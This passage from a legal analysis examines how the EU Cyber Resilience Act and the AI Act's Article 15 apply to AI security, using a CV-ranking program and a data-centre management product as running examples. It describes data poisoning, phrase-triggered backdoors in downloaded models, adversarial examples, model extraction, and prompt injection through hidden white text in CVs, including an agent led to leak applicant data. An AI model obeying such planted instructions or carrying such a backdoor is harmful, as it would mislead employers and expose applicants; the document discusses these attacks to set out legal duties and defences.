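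Point 1 of Annex I fills this gap by requiring manufacturers to design, develop and produce products with an appropriate level of cybersecurity. In the March *CRA draft guidance*, the Commission explained that point 1 also covers risks that the more specific requirements do not adequately address. A manufacturer that identifies data poisoning as a relevant risk must therefore deal with it, even though no clause of the CRA mentions training data.

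**Model poisoning** is tampering with a ready-made component that a developer uses in training. The open-weight model that the recruitment company downloaded might contain a backdoor that puts any CV with a certain phrase at the top of the list. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove such a backdoor. The company's due diligence on components should cover this risk. Under point 1, the company also cannot sell the product with a known backdoor that an attacker could use.

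**Adversarial examples** are inputs designed to make a model err, often through changes that a person would not notice. How far the CRA covers them depends on what the model's output controls. A burglar might wear glasses with a printed pattern that makes a face-recognition door lock identify him as the owner. The CRA's access-control requirement covers this, because the lock has let in somebody it should have kept out. The same trick might make a bird-identification app call a sparrow an eagle, but the CRA's requirements would hardly apply, since nobody's security depends on the answer.

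The CV ranker falls in between. An applicant might find that swapping a few words for synonyms raises their score without changing their qualifications. The CRA's detailed requirements fit this case poorly because the applicant has not broken into the system or altered anyone else's data. Article 15 of the AI Act fits better because it covers attempts to alter a system's outputs, although it may be hard to distinguish an attack from a well-written CV.

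**Confidentiality attacks** extract information that should stay secret. Someone could query the ranking model until it outputs a phone number from a CV in its training data, or send it enough CVs to build a copy of it from its answers. The CRA requires manufacturers to protect the confidentiality of stored and processed data by encryption "and by using other technical means". Encryption does little to prevent these attacks, because the information leaks through the model's answers. The manufacturer would need other means, such as removing contact details before training or limiting how many queries one user can make. The CRA's data-minimisation rule also supports removing contact details, since a model doesn't need phone numbers to rank CVs.

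**Model flaws** are the vaguest item, and the AI Act does not define them. A flaw is a weakness that an attacker might use, rather than an attack itself. For example, the ranking model might have learned to give high scores to very long CVs, which applicants could exploit by adding pages of filler. The CRA's definition of a vulnerability includes any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit, so a model flaw can count as one if somebody can use it to cause harm.

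The CRA can thus cover most of these attacks when they threaten security, but largely through general clauses that leave the manufacturer to identify the danger. The two laws are more specific about high-risk systems. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 77*, the CRA risk assessment for such a system should consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its "use, behaviour or performance". It should include AI-specific vulnerabilities "such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks" and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. A CRA recital has almost the same wording.

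The reference to fundamental rights broadens what the assessment has to cover. A security engineer might record a poisoned ranking model only as a loss of data integrity. Under the recital, the engineer should also ask whether the model would rank women or older applicants lower. But recitals only guide the interpretation of a law and do not create duties on their own, so a manufacturer that ignored this one would face legal trouble mainly because its risk assessment was incomplete.

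### Prompt injection and the ban on known vulnerabilities

Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody hides instructions in content that a language model will read. For example, a job applicant could add a line to a CV, in white text on a white background, telling the model to rank them first. The employer would not see the line, but the program extracts all the text and passes it to the model. The attack can work because the model receives its developer's instructions and the applicant's document as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. Developers have made models better at ignoring injected instructions, but nobody has shown a language model that resists every attempt.

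Prompt injection fits the general rule in Article 15 of the AI Act about third parties who try to alter a system's outputs, and it could also count as an adversarial example, though the article does not mention it. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV has permission to submit the CV but not to decide where it ranks. The nearest clause in the CRA protects the integrity of commands as well as data. The hidden line leaves the employer's stored instructions unchanged but makes the program do something else, which is probably close enough to manipulating a command. The clause does not fit a "jailbreak", in which users themselves get a model to break its rules, because it covers only manipulation that the user has not authorised.

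It is less clear whether a manufacturer can sell a product with this weakness at all, because the CRA bans the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The CRA defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical operational conditions. The Commission gives the example of a smartphone flaw that falls outside this definition because an attacker can exploit it only by opening the phone and tampering with it, for instance with a laser. A weakness that an attacker can exploit with white text in a CV easily meets the definition, since anyone with a word processor can write such text.

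#### The case for a ban

On a strict reading, a product susceptible to prompt injection may not be sold. The susceptibility can be exploited in everyday conditions, and the whole industry knows about it. The definitions do not require that a fix exist, and they do not exempt a weakness that every competitor shares.

This would keep off the market any product that lets a language model read text from strangers and act on it. Product law does sometimes make manufacturers wait until they can make a product safe. The Commission wrote in the draft guidance that a manufacturer that cannot adequately address a risk may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose, and that cost alone does not justify leaving such a risk in place.

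#### The case for treating it as a risk to reduce

The words that introduce the list tie the ban to the risk assessment, which supports a risk-based reading. The European Commission says in its FAQs that the CRA does not require a product to be free of all vulnerabilities. Whether a vulnerability is exploitable depends on circumstances such as how much access an attacker needs and what other protections are in place.

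The definition also refers to flaws in a product rather than in a model. The Commission describes a router that contains a faulty software library but never calls the faulty functions, so nobody can exploit the fault. A language model's weakness can be just as harmless in some products. For example, an attacker gains nothing from a hidden instruction if the program only summarises a document for the person who wrote it.

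The word "known" offers some further support. According to the CRA's recitals, a European vulnerability database will help manufacturers detect known exploitable vulnerabilities in their products. This suggests that the drafters were thinking of identified flaws in particular products rather than the general weakness of a whole technology. Passwords are a fair comparison. An attacker can guess any password with enough attempts, but nobody thinks this makes a login screen illegal. Manufacturers limit attempts and add other checks.

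The Commission's final guidance also suggests that the ban is somewhat flexible. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) explains that a manufacturer that discovers an exploitable vulnerability shortly before release may weigh the danger against a genuine reason for a short delay. This is only modest support, because it assumes that a fix is coming, and prompt injection may have no complete fix.

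#### What a manufacturer would have to do

The risk-based reading is better because it fits the CRA's wording and the Commission's explanations. It also avoids banning a large group of products through a phrase that seems to have been written for ordinary software bugs. The CRA's main duties do not apply until December 2027, so no authority has yet had to enforce either reading.

But the risk-based reading would still require the company to address specific attacks it knows about. Suppose the recruitment company's own testers find that one line of white text sends any CV to the top. The company should not be able to excuse this as a general property of language models. Before release, it would have to take some measure against the attack, such as removing invisible text or comparing the model's ranking with a second check that does not use the same input.

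Other attacks will probably remain possible after that. The company must then show that the remaining risk is low enough for the product's purpose, and it cannot set the acceptable level itself. Under the draft guidance, the company compares the remaining risk with the law's threshold, and Schutzwerk reports that the final version takes the same approach.

A warning to customers is not enough either. Schutzwerk gives the example of a control system whose manual says "operate in trusted networks only", an instruction that does not replace authentication. A warning to use only trustworthy documents would make no sense for a CV ranker, because strangers write the CVs. It could be reasonable for a program that answers questions about a company's own manuals, if outsiders cannot edit them and the manufacturer really designed and sold the program for that use.

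### Whether language models are precise enough

In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, the legal scholar Ludvigsen (2025) doubts that language models belong in security work at all. He argues that every requirement in Annex I demands precision, that language models lack it, and that they therefore cannot replace existing systems for meeting those requirements. He is writing about language models that write or run security software, such as a model that decides which connections a firewall should block, but his argument would also affect many AI products that rely on a model for their own security.

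Ludvigsen asserts this lack of precision rather than testing it. His evidence that models write poor code comes largely from 2022 and 2023 studies of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and models have become far better at programming since then. His argument about scale is less dated. He writes that an error rate above a couple of percent is unacceptable in a system that handles thousands of requests per second, and that even about 99 percent accuracy would not be enough for many security tasks. At 1,000 requests per second, a model that is right 99 percent of the time makes ten mistakes a second, or 864,000 a day. Attackers make this worse by searching for an input that fools the model and then reusing it.

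However, Annex I of the CRA asks for an "appropriate" level of security, not the kind of precision Ludvigsen suggests. Many of its requirements are matters of degree. Manufacturers must "limit" attack surfaces, "reduce" the impact of incidents and "minimise" harm to other networks. The CRA also covers antivirus software and intrusion detection systems, which miss some attacks and raise false alarms. If occasional errors ruled out compliance, these products could not comply either.

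The two laws are closer in the level of cybersecurity they require than Ludvigsen suggests. He is also surprised that Article 15 requires only "appropriate" cybersecurity, which he considers weaker than the "state of the art" and out of line with the CRA. But point 1 of the CRA's Annex I also says "appropriate", and the CRA's list mentions the state of the art only in connection with protecting confidential data.

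Ludvigsen's argument is strongest where a language model is the only safeguard. If a model alone controls access to a confidential file, an attacker who tricks it once gets the file. The manufacturer will struggle to defend that as an appropriate control mechanism when ordinary software could check the user's permissions exactly. A model that flags suspicious logins for a person to review is easier to defend. Ludvigsen proposes surrounding language models with secondary systems, which could be much simpler software with predictable behaviour.

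### Limiting what an agent can do

An AI agent plans a task and carries out the steps itself, using tools such as email, a browser or a database. Neither law has a separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act regulates them as AI systems, and that the duties that apply depend mainly on what the agent does and whom it affects. One of its examples is a recruitment agent that screens and ranks CVs, schedules interviews through a calendar and drafts rejection emails.

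Prompt injection is much more dangerous in such an agent than in a simple ranker. A hidden instruction in a CV might make it reject every other applicant or email their details to an outside address. The agent has permission to read the files and send the emails, so the attacker does not need to break into anything.

Nannini and colleagues identify a particular compliance challenge in using controls outside the generative model to minimise an agent's privileges. Privileges are the permissions that decide which data an agent can read and which actions it can take. A developer could write "never email anyone outside the company" in the model's instructions, but a hidden instruction might override that. An email server that blocks the agent's messages to outside addresses would stop them even if the model were fooled.

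Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard for Article 15's cybersecurity rule must deal with privileges at the architectural level when it covers systems that use tools. They infer this from the AI Act's requirements rather than from the draft cybersecurity standard (prEN 18282), which was still confidential when they wrote. They also noted that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents.

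The inference is sound, and the CRA supports it at least as well as Article 15 does. Its requirements on access control, attack surface and damage limitation all favour giving an agent no more access than its task needs. For the recruitment agent, this could work as follows:

1. One part of the program reads the CVs but cannot send email or open other files.
2. It passes on only a score and an applicant number, so that hidden instructions have no way to travel further.
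3. A second part, which never sees the CVs, proposes interview times and draft emails.
4. Ordinary software checks each recipient against the list of applicants, and a person approves any rejection before it goes out.

The provider needs to know everything the agent can reach before designing anything like this. Nannini and colleagues consider the provider's basic compliance task to be an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The same inventory would also help with the CRA's risk assessment, because a manufacturer has to map an attack surface before it can limit it.

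Strictly limiting the recruitment agent's privileges would stop it from leaking files but would leave its ranking of applicants open to manipulation. The agent must be able to rank applicants, so a hidden instruction that only improves the attacker's own score uses no forbidden permission. The provider would still have to protect the output itself, for example by testing the model against known injection techniques and having a person review unusual rankings.

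### AI products that are not high-risk

Article 15 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems. The novelists' editing tool, the assistant in smart glasses and most household chatbots therefore have no accuracy level to meet under the Act and no list of AI-specific attacks to consider. Ludvigsen thinks this matters less than it seems, because other EU cybersecurity rules cover these systems. He is largely right about products covered by the CRA, since their manufacturers must assess the risks of both intended and reasonably foreseeable use.

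No binding provision of the CRA directs these manufacturers to consider poisoned data or hidden instructions, and the recitals that mention AI-specific vulnerabilities concern high-risk systems. A careful maker of an email assistant would still identify prompt injection as a risk, because the product normally reads messages from strangers. A less careful one could fill in a conventional checklist, encrypt everything, and miss the most important attack. Its risk assessment would be inadequate, but a market surveillance authority would need staff who understand AI to notice the problem.

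Some of these products will face a stricter check. The CRA lists general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes as important products, along with internet-connected toys that can talk to children. Their manufacturers may need an outside assessor, even if the AI Act places only transparency duties on the same product. The stricter check adds no accuracy requirements, so a talking toy that gives a child wrong answers can comply with the CRA as long as nobody can use it to spy on the child or take control of it.

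Neither Article 15 of the AI Act nor the CRA applies to a browser-only chatbot that is not high-risk. Data protection law still requires the company to secure personal data, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models have their own security duties. But if a small company falls outside NIS 2 and runs such a chatbot on a less capable model, no product-security law requires it to test for prompt injection, even if the chatbot can read its users' email.

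## How meeting the Cyber Resilience Act counts towards the AI Act

The recruitment company does not have to prove its program's security twice. Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. Article 12 also determines which law's assessment procedure the company follows. This matters because the two laws require outside assessment for different products.

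### The three conditions

A high-risk AI system that falls under the CRA "shall be deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if:

1. the product has the security properties in Part I of the CRA's Annex I
2. the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet Part II of that annex
3. the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates that the product achieves the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

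The CRA already requires every product to meet both parts of Annex I, so the only new condition is the one about the declaration, which is oddly worded. Annex V of the CRA lists what a declaration must contain, including the names of the product and its maker, a statement that the product complies, the standards used and any notified body involved. Test results are not on the list, so a declaration can hardly "demonstrate" a level of security in the ordinary sense of the word.

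The recitals help only a little. Recital 51 of the CRA has the weaker wording that the declaration "covered" the Article 15 requirements, while recital 77 of the EU AI Act keeps "demonstrated". The most sensible reading is that the declaration must expressly mention Article 15 and point to the evidence in the technical documentation, which has to contain the risk assessment and the test reports anyway. The mention of Article 15 and the pointer to the evidence would fit in the "additional information" field in Annex V. A declaration that mentions only the CRA would probably not be enough.

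Both recitals also contain the words "in so far as" and refer to "parts" of a declaration, which suggests that a company can use the rule for some of Article 15's cybersecurity requirements and prove directly that it meets the rest. Article 12 itself reads more as if the rule applies to all of those requirements or none of them.

A market surveillance authority can still check whether a product "deemed to comply" meets the conditions. If a simple attack defeats the ranking program, the program may not have met Annex I, in which case it does not get the benefit of Article 12.

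Meeting Article 15 of the AI Act does not count as meeting the CRA. Providers of systems outside the CRA, such as X-ray software that is a medical device or a CV ranker that employers use through a web page, cannot rely on the CRA and have to show compliance with Article 15 directly.

### What the rule leaves out

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover accuracy or robustness, though the AI Act puts them in the same article as cybersecurity. Robustness can be hard to separate from security. If a CV-screening program loses half of an applicant's work history because her CV has an unusual two-column layout, that is a robustness problem. If another applicant deliberately rewords his CV to exploit a weakness in the model, that is a cybersecurity problem, because the AI Act lists adversarial examples among the attacks. One set of tests might reveal both weaknesses, but the company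 can use Article 12 only for the one exploited by the deliberate attack.

The AI Act's other high-risk duties also still apply, so the provider needs a risk management system, suitable training data, automatic logs, instructions for employers, human oversight, a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. A program can meet the CRA's security requirements and still rank women lower than equally qualified men.

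The CRA reduces the paperwork. A company can include its cybersecurity risk assessment in the risk assessment the AI Act requires, and it can prepare one set of technical documentation and one declaration of conformity for both laws.

Meeting the CRA helps machinery makers less, because the AI requirements for a product such as an industrial robot will come through the Machinery Regulation. According to a CRA recital, meeting the CRA "could facilitate" compliance with the Machinery Regulation's rules on protection against corruption and on reliable control systems. But the manufacturer has to demonstrate the overlap, for example by applying a standard that covers both laws, and no provision deems the robot to comply with those rules because it meets the CRA.

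### The CRA's tiers and their assessment routes

The CRA sorts products into a default tier, two classes of "important" products and a "critical" tier, which differ only in their assessment.

| Tier | Products | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Everything not listed, including most AI software | Self-assessment, with outside assessment optional |
| Important, class I | 19 categories, including browsers, operating systems, network management systems and smart-home assistants | Self-assessment if the manufacturer fully applies harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable certification scheme, otherwise a notified body |
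| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion detection and prevention systems, hypervisors, container runtimes, tamper-resistant chips | A notified body or a suitable European cybersecurity certificate |
| Critical | Hardware security boxes, smart meter gateways, smartcards | A European cybersecurity certificate if the Commission requires one, otherwise the same routes as class II |

A manufacturer that needs a notified body can choose between two procedures. In a type examination, the notified body examines the product's technical design, a specimen and the manufacturer's vulnerability handling. The manufacturer then ensures that the products it sells match the approved type. Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. This may suit a company that releases many products.

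Notified bodies could be in short supply. The European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting of its CRA expert group, records that participants expected most requests to be for type examination. They also thought competition for assessors could increase because some makers of default products may want an outside assessment too.

#### How a product's core functionality decides its tier

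A product belongs to a listed category only if it has that category's "core functionality". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes each category and gives examples. A news app with a built-in browser does not count as a browser. A smartphone has an operating system and often a password manager, but neither is its core functionality, so it generally stays in the default tier. An operating system that comes with a calculator is still in class I.

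An important component therefore does not make the product important. The product's manufacturer must still secure all of it, including the component, so the maker of the news app must consider attacks through the browser.

#### Listed products that often contain AI

The Commission's description of browsers includes "browsers with AI agent integration", so a browser whose agent can fill in forms and buy things is a class I product. Class I also includes antivirus software, connected toys that talk to children, and home security cameras, many of which recognise people. Intrusion detection systems, which often use machine learning to spot unusual traffic, are in class II.

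The category of smart-home virtual assistants is harder to delimit. It covers internet-connected products that process requests in natural language and then give access to other services or "control the functions of connected devices in residential settings". A smart speaker clearly fits. A chatbot app that can order groceries would also fit if "in residential settings" applies only to controlling devices, because the app gives access to another service. But the category's name and the core-functionality test both support a narrower reading. An app that people use mainly for writing and programming is probably a default product, even if it can also control lights.

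The list has no category for language models or for AI agents in general. An agent that reads a company's email and runs code can therefore be a default product that its maker assesses alone, while a browser without AI is in class I. This ranking is hard to justify by risk. The Commission can add categories through a delegated act, normally allowing at least 12 months before the stricter assessment applies.

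Most of these products are not high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 12 of the CRA does not apply to them, and their makers follow the CRA's own procedure.

### Which procedure a high-risk system follows

The AI Act has its own assessment routes, which depend on why the system is high-risk:

- **Biometric systems listed in Annex III**, such as software that picks out wanted people in a crowd. The provider can choose between internal control, which is self-assessment, and a notified body, but only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
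- **All other uses listed in Annex III**, including recruitment, lending and critical infrastructure. The provider uses internal control.
- **AI in products under Section A of Annex I**, such as lifts. The provider follows the procedure in the product's own law.

Under Article 12(2) of the CRA, the AI Act's assessment procedure normally covers the CRA's requirements as well, so a company goes through one assessment instead of two. If the AI Act requires a notified body, that body can also check compliance with the CRA's requirements, but only if it has shown that it meets the CRA's criteria for assessors. For example, it must be independent of the manufacturer and have staff who know the essential cybersecurity requirements.

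The third paragraph contains an exception. Without it, the maker of an important product might avoid an outside assessor by adding a high-risk AI function, because the AI Act lets providers assess most high-risk systems themselves. The exception applies when:

- the product is important or critical under the CRA
- the CRA would require a notified body or a certificate for it
- the AI Act would allow internal control.

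In that case, the CRA's procedure applies to the CRA's security requirements, and the provider uses internal control to assess the AI Act's other requirements. The exception does not cover a class I manufacturer that has fully applied the relevant standards, because the CRA already lets it assess its own product.

The fourth paragraph lets manufacturers of these products take part in AI regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. The recruitment company could use one to find out whether its defences against hidden instructions satisfy the authority before it sells the program. The AI Act protects participants from its fines if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection can cover fines under another law only if the authority for that law was actively involved, so the company should ask for the CRA authority to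 take part. The CRA also allows member states to set up separate cyber resilience sandboxes.

### The recruitment program, from classification to declaration

The program is a default product under the CRA because none of the listed categories describes software that ranks job applicants. The large amount of personal data it processes does not change its tier. Such processing is among the CRA's criteria for important products, but the Commission uses those criteria when it changes the list, and they do not determine the tier of an individual product.

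As a high-risk recruitment system, the program goes through internal control under the AI Act. The exception for important and critical products does not apply, so this one procedure covers both laws. The company would then proceed roughly as follows:

1. It assesses the risks to the installed program, the ranking server and the model together. Besides stolen passwords and unpatched software, it considers poisoned training data, a backdoor in the downloaded model and hidden text in CVs.
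2. It tests its defences against each relevant attack and keeps the reports. For example, it might add hidden instructions to 500 ordinary CVs and measure how far each one moves up the ranking.
3. It separately measures accuracy and robustness, and checks the training data for bias, because Article 12 does not help with these.
4. It checks its quality management system and compares the technical documentation with the AI Act's high-risk requirements. It also confirms that it really developed the program, and will monitor it after sale, as the documentation describes.
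5. It signs one declaration of conformity for both laws, which mentions the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 and identifies the relevant test reports.
6. It applies the CE marking and registers the system in the EU's database for high-risk AI.

Neither law requires a notified body or any other outside assessor to examine the program, even if it screens thousands of job seekers. This is normal for a default product under the CRA, but it may surprise applicants, whose chances of an interview can depend on the program's output. By contrast, the CRA may require a notified body to assess a smart door lock.

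The AI Act's rules for recruitment systems start to apply nine days before the CRA, so a company that launches its program during those days cannot yet rely on Article 12 of the CRA. It would be wise to show compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act directly. The tests are the same either way, so the difference is mostly in the paperwork.

### A network management product with a safety function

Suppose another company sells software that monitors and configures the servers and switches in commercial data centres. One function uses a model to predict from temperature and power readings when a rack of servers will overheat, and cuts the power before a fire can start.

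#### Its class under the Cyber Resilience Act

Network management systems are in class I. The Commission describes them as products that manage connected network elements, including servers and switches, by monitoring them and controlling their network operations and configuration. The company's software does this, and its additional function of preventing fires does not take it out of the category. A fire-prevention system that could also change a few network settings would have a different core functionality and would probably be a default product.

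#### Its class under the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. A recital describes these as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The overheating model is very similar, because it protects the building and the people in it, and the data centre could operate without it. Data centre services also count as critical digital infrastructure, although one company's private server room generally would not.

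Most other AI in network management would not be high-risk on this basis. Predicting traffic to speed up the network does not protect anyone's safety. A model that detects intruders does protect the network, but the recital excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. Software that steers all the traffic may fall outside the recital's description because the network cannot function without it. It is strange that a component could avoid high-risk classification because it is indispensable. Recitals are not binding, so a court might not accept that result where a failure would endanger people.

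The company should also check the current definition of a safety component, which the Omnibus amended (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Council of the EU called the notion "decisive" for classification, so a classification from 2025 may be out of date. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported in July 2026 that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were still a draft. The safe assumption remains that a model that cuts power to prevent fires is high-risk.

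#### Its assessment

The AI Act allows internal control for critical infrastructure, so the assessment depends on whether the company fully applies suitable standards under the CRA.

If the company applies a suitable standard, it can assess the whole product itself. If it does not, or if no such standard exists, a notified body must assess compliance with the CRA's security requirements, while the company assesses accuracy, robustness, human oversight and the other AI Act requirements. ETSI is drafting a standard for network management systems. *Essential cybersecurity requirements for Network Management Systems (NMS)* (2026) was an interim draft in April, with publication planned for the second half of the year.

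The company would still need a notified body if it argued that only the overheating model is a high-risk AI system and the rest of the product is ordinary software, because a class I product without high-risk AI follows the same CRA procedure. It might avoid the notified body by selling the model as a separate add-on. The add-on does not manage a network by itself, so it could be a default product that the company assesses itself. But if the company designed the two parts to work together, the authorities might treat them as one product, as the Commission does with a fitness wearable and its app.

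### Whether general security measures are enough

The main difficulty with Article 12 is that a product might be deemed secure under the AI Act even though nobody has tested it against attacks on AI. The recruitment company might encrypt its data, restrict access to its server and hire specialists to attack its network, but never test the ranking model. It could then sign the declaration and treat Article 15 as satisfied. If that were allowed, Article 12 would cancel the AI Act's rules on data poisoning and adversarial examples for many of the systems they are meant to protect.

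The network management company could avoid a notified body, without necessarily breaking any rule, by fully applying a CRA standard for its category. If the standard covers passwords, updates and encryption but not attacks on models, no outside assessor checks whether false temperature readings could make the product shut down a healthy data centre. The presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, but the manufacturer decides whether any are missing.

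The condition about the declaration begins to resolve this difficulty. All three conditions must hold, and this one would be pointless if meeting Annex I were always enough. The manufacturer has to show the level of security that Article 15 requires, which includes measures against the named attacks where appropriate. A company that has never considered poisoned data has no basis for declaring that it has reached that level.

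Recital 77 of the AI Act supports this reading. It introduces the duty to consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks with the words "To that end", immediately after describing how CRA compliance can count towards the AI Act. Recital 51 of the CRA uses "For that purpose" at the same point. The wider risk assessment is therefore part of what a manufacturer does to benefit from Article 12 of the CRA.

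Under the CRA's binding rules, a manufacturer that has to consider an attack will usually have to test for it too. Once the risk assessment identifies an attack as relevant, the manufacturer must design the product to deal with it. Part II of Annex I requires effective and regular security tests, and the technical documentation must include the test reports. A manufacturer could still leave out tests for an attack that is unrealistic for its product, but it should explain why in the documentation. For example, if the overheating model never learns from customers' data, poisoning by a customer is not a relevant risk.

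This reading of the law is convincing, and general security measures alone should not be enough for a product with a realistic risk of attacks on its model. It is less reassuring in practice, because the manufacturer writes the risk assessment and signs the declaration. For most high-risk systems, nobody else reads either document before the product goes on sale, and an authority may not look at them until something has gone wrong.

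Even a notified body may not solve the problem. Under the exception for important and critical products, it assesses the CRA's essential requirements, while the provider assesses compliance with the other aspects of the AI Act. It is unclear which of them must assess the extra level of protection that Article 15 requires. The notified body must examine the technical documentation, including the risk assessment, so it should notice if attacks on the model are missing. However, an assessor who knows networks well but has little experience with machine learning might overlook the omission.

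A standard covering attacks on AI would help manufacturers more than another general security standard. Nannini and colleagues describe the draft prEN 18282 as the AI Act's standard for AI-specific cybersecurity, and it could give manufacturers a specific standard to cite in the declaration.

### The Commission's guidance on how the two laws interact

The Commission has been preparing separate guidance on these questions. In October 2025, the news service MLex reported that a new work stream would bring together the CRA expert group and national authorities from the European AI Board (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission to clarify AI Act interplay with cyber rules*). The work stream first met in November, and participants then drew up an initial list of questions on scope, definitions, overlapping security duties, conformity assessment and reporting, according to *EU AI, cyber resilience parties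 compile initial list of questions* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

According to the expert group's June minutes, the Commission worked with its AI Office and based the guidance on questions that stakeholders had asked. It presented draft questions and answers at a second joint meeting on 20 May 2026 and took written comments until 3 June. The minutes mention security requirements, conformity assessment and incident reporting as subjects, but do not record the draft answers. The Commission was "tentatively" working towards adoption by the end of 2026, together with similar guidance on the EU's digital resilience rules for financial companies.

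The Commission does not appear to have published the guidance by early December 2026, and its general CRA guidance from July does not fill the gap. The timetable could still change in either direction. The Commission published the general guidance in July, although it had told the expert group in June that it would probably adopt it shortly after the summer.

It would be especially useful to manufacturers if the Commission explained what a declaration must contain to "demonstrate" the level of security that Article 15 requires, and whether a notified body that assesses an important product under the CRA must also examine the product's defences against attacks on the model. It should not matter whether the Commission does this in formal guidance or in a list of frequently asked questions, because it told the expert group that both have, in principle, equal authority.

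## The technical standards that make the requirements testable

Suppose the recruitment company hides instructions in 500 ordinary CVs and finds that 20 of them move to the top of the ranking. Both laws require an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, but neither specifies whether 20 out of 500 is appropriate. The number also depends on the tester. Someone who copies five well-known phrases from the internet will find fewer problems than someone who spends a week adapting phrases to this model, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same program.

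A standard can settle some of this by specifying which attacks to try, how much the tester should know about the model, and what result counts as a pass. Machinery standards can be very exact, because a finger either fits through the gap in a guard or it doesn't. Security standards are usually less exact, because attackers change their methods in response. IBF Solutions, a compliance company, warns in *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act* that the CRA standards will not define security as concretely as machinery standards define safety. One planned standard will offer security measures at different levels, so the manufacturer will still have to choose a level based on its own risk assessment.

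### What a manufacturer does without a standard

No harmonised standard for the CRA had been cited in the Official Journal by 30 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026), and none appears to have been cited since. The requirements will apply anyway, and a manufacturer without a standard must describe its own solution in the technical documentation, as Sorena's *Harmonised standards and common specifications* explains.

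The recruitment company would have to write its own test plan and justify its use of 500 CVs, its choice of phrases, and its judgment of whether 20 successes were too many. It can borrow from existing standards. The Joint Research Centre's *Cyber security standards* describes an April 2024 report in which the Commission's research service and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, matched existing standards to each CRA requirement. But following these standards creates no presumption of conformity, so an authority can ask the company to prove that they were enough.

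Outside assessors also need something to test against. In June, the European Commission told its expert group that it was outlining "pragmatic options" for using alternatives to accredit assessors where standards are missing.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's standards

The Commission requested 41 CRA standards in February 2025 under mandate M/606. Fifteen are horizontal standards for any kind of product, and 26 cover the categories of important and critical products. When CEN, CENELEC and ETSI accepted the request that April, they committed to delivering the standards by 11 December 2026, a year before the CRA applies, but they will deliver most of them late.

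The standards on general principles and on vulnerability handling were originally due on 30 August 2026, and the product standards on 30 October. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission proposed a two-month extension in July and adopted a three-month one on 10 November, after both deadlines had passed. The new deadlines are the end of November 2026 and the end of January 2027.

The first standards came out on 18 November. EN 40000-1-1 defines the vocabulary, and EN 40000-1-2 sets out principles for managing a product's risks from design to the end of its life. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* calls the publication a sign that the framework "is becoming operational". This is a bit generous, because IBF Solutions says there are no plans to cite EN 40000-1-2 in the Official Journal. Without that citation, a manufacturer that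 follows the standard fully still gets no presumption of conformity. IBF Solutions expects only one horizontal standard to be cited, the draft prEN 40000-1-3 on vulnerability handling.

The most important horizontal standard for testing a product is prEN 40000-1-4, which will contain the technical measures, such as access control and secure updates. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (July 2026) kept the deadline for these technical requirements at 30 October 2027, which leaves very little time to redesign a product before the CRA's main duties apply six weeks later.

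The product standards are further along. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that ETSI had opened the approval process for 17 of them. They cover products such as browsers, operating systems and antivirus software, and the drafts are public. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Where the CRA stands today*, the comment periods ended between mid-September and mid-November. ETSI must now deal with the comments, and the Commission must assess each finished standard before citing it.

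### The AI Act's standards

The Commission first requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards were not ready by then, and an updated request, M/613, now governs the work. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, but most of these standards seem unlikely to meet that date.

The standard for Article 15's cybersecurity rule is prEN 18282. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that the draft was due on 27 August 2025 but went out for public comment on 7 May 2026. In Germany the comment period ends on 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. The standards on other high-risk duties are also late. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May too. The draft on logging followed on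 28 May, more than 15 months late, and CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) lists its publication for 30 May 2027. This would leave providers about six months before the high-risk rules apply to recruitment and other listed uses. The quality management standard is ahead of the rest. Its comment period ended in January 2026, according to adamleonsmith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

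| Standard | Date missed | Current target | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 40000-1-1 and 1-2 (CRA vocabulary, principles) | 30 August 2026 | Met | Published 18 November |
| prEN 40000-1-3 (CRA vulnerability handling) | 30 August 2026 | End of November 2026 | Apparently still a draft |
| prEN 40000-1-4 (CRA technical measures) | None yet | 30 October 2027 | Draft |
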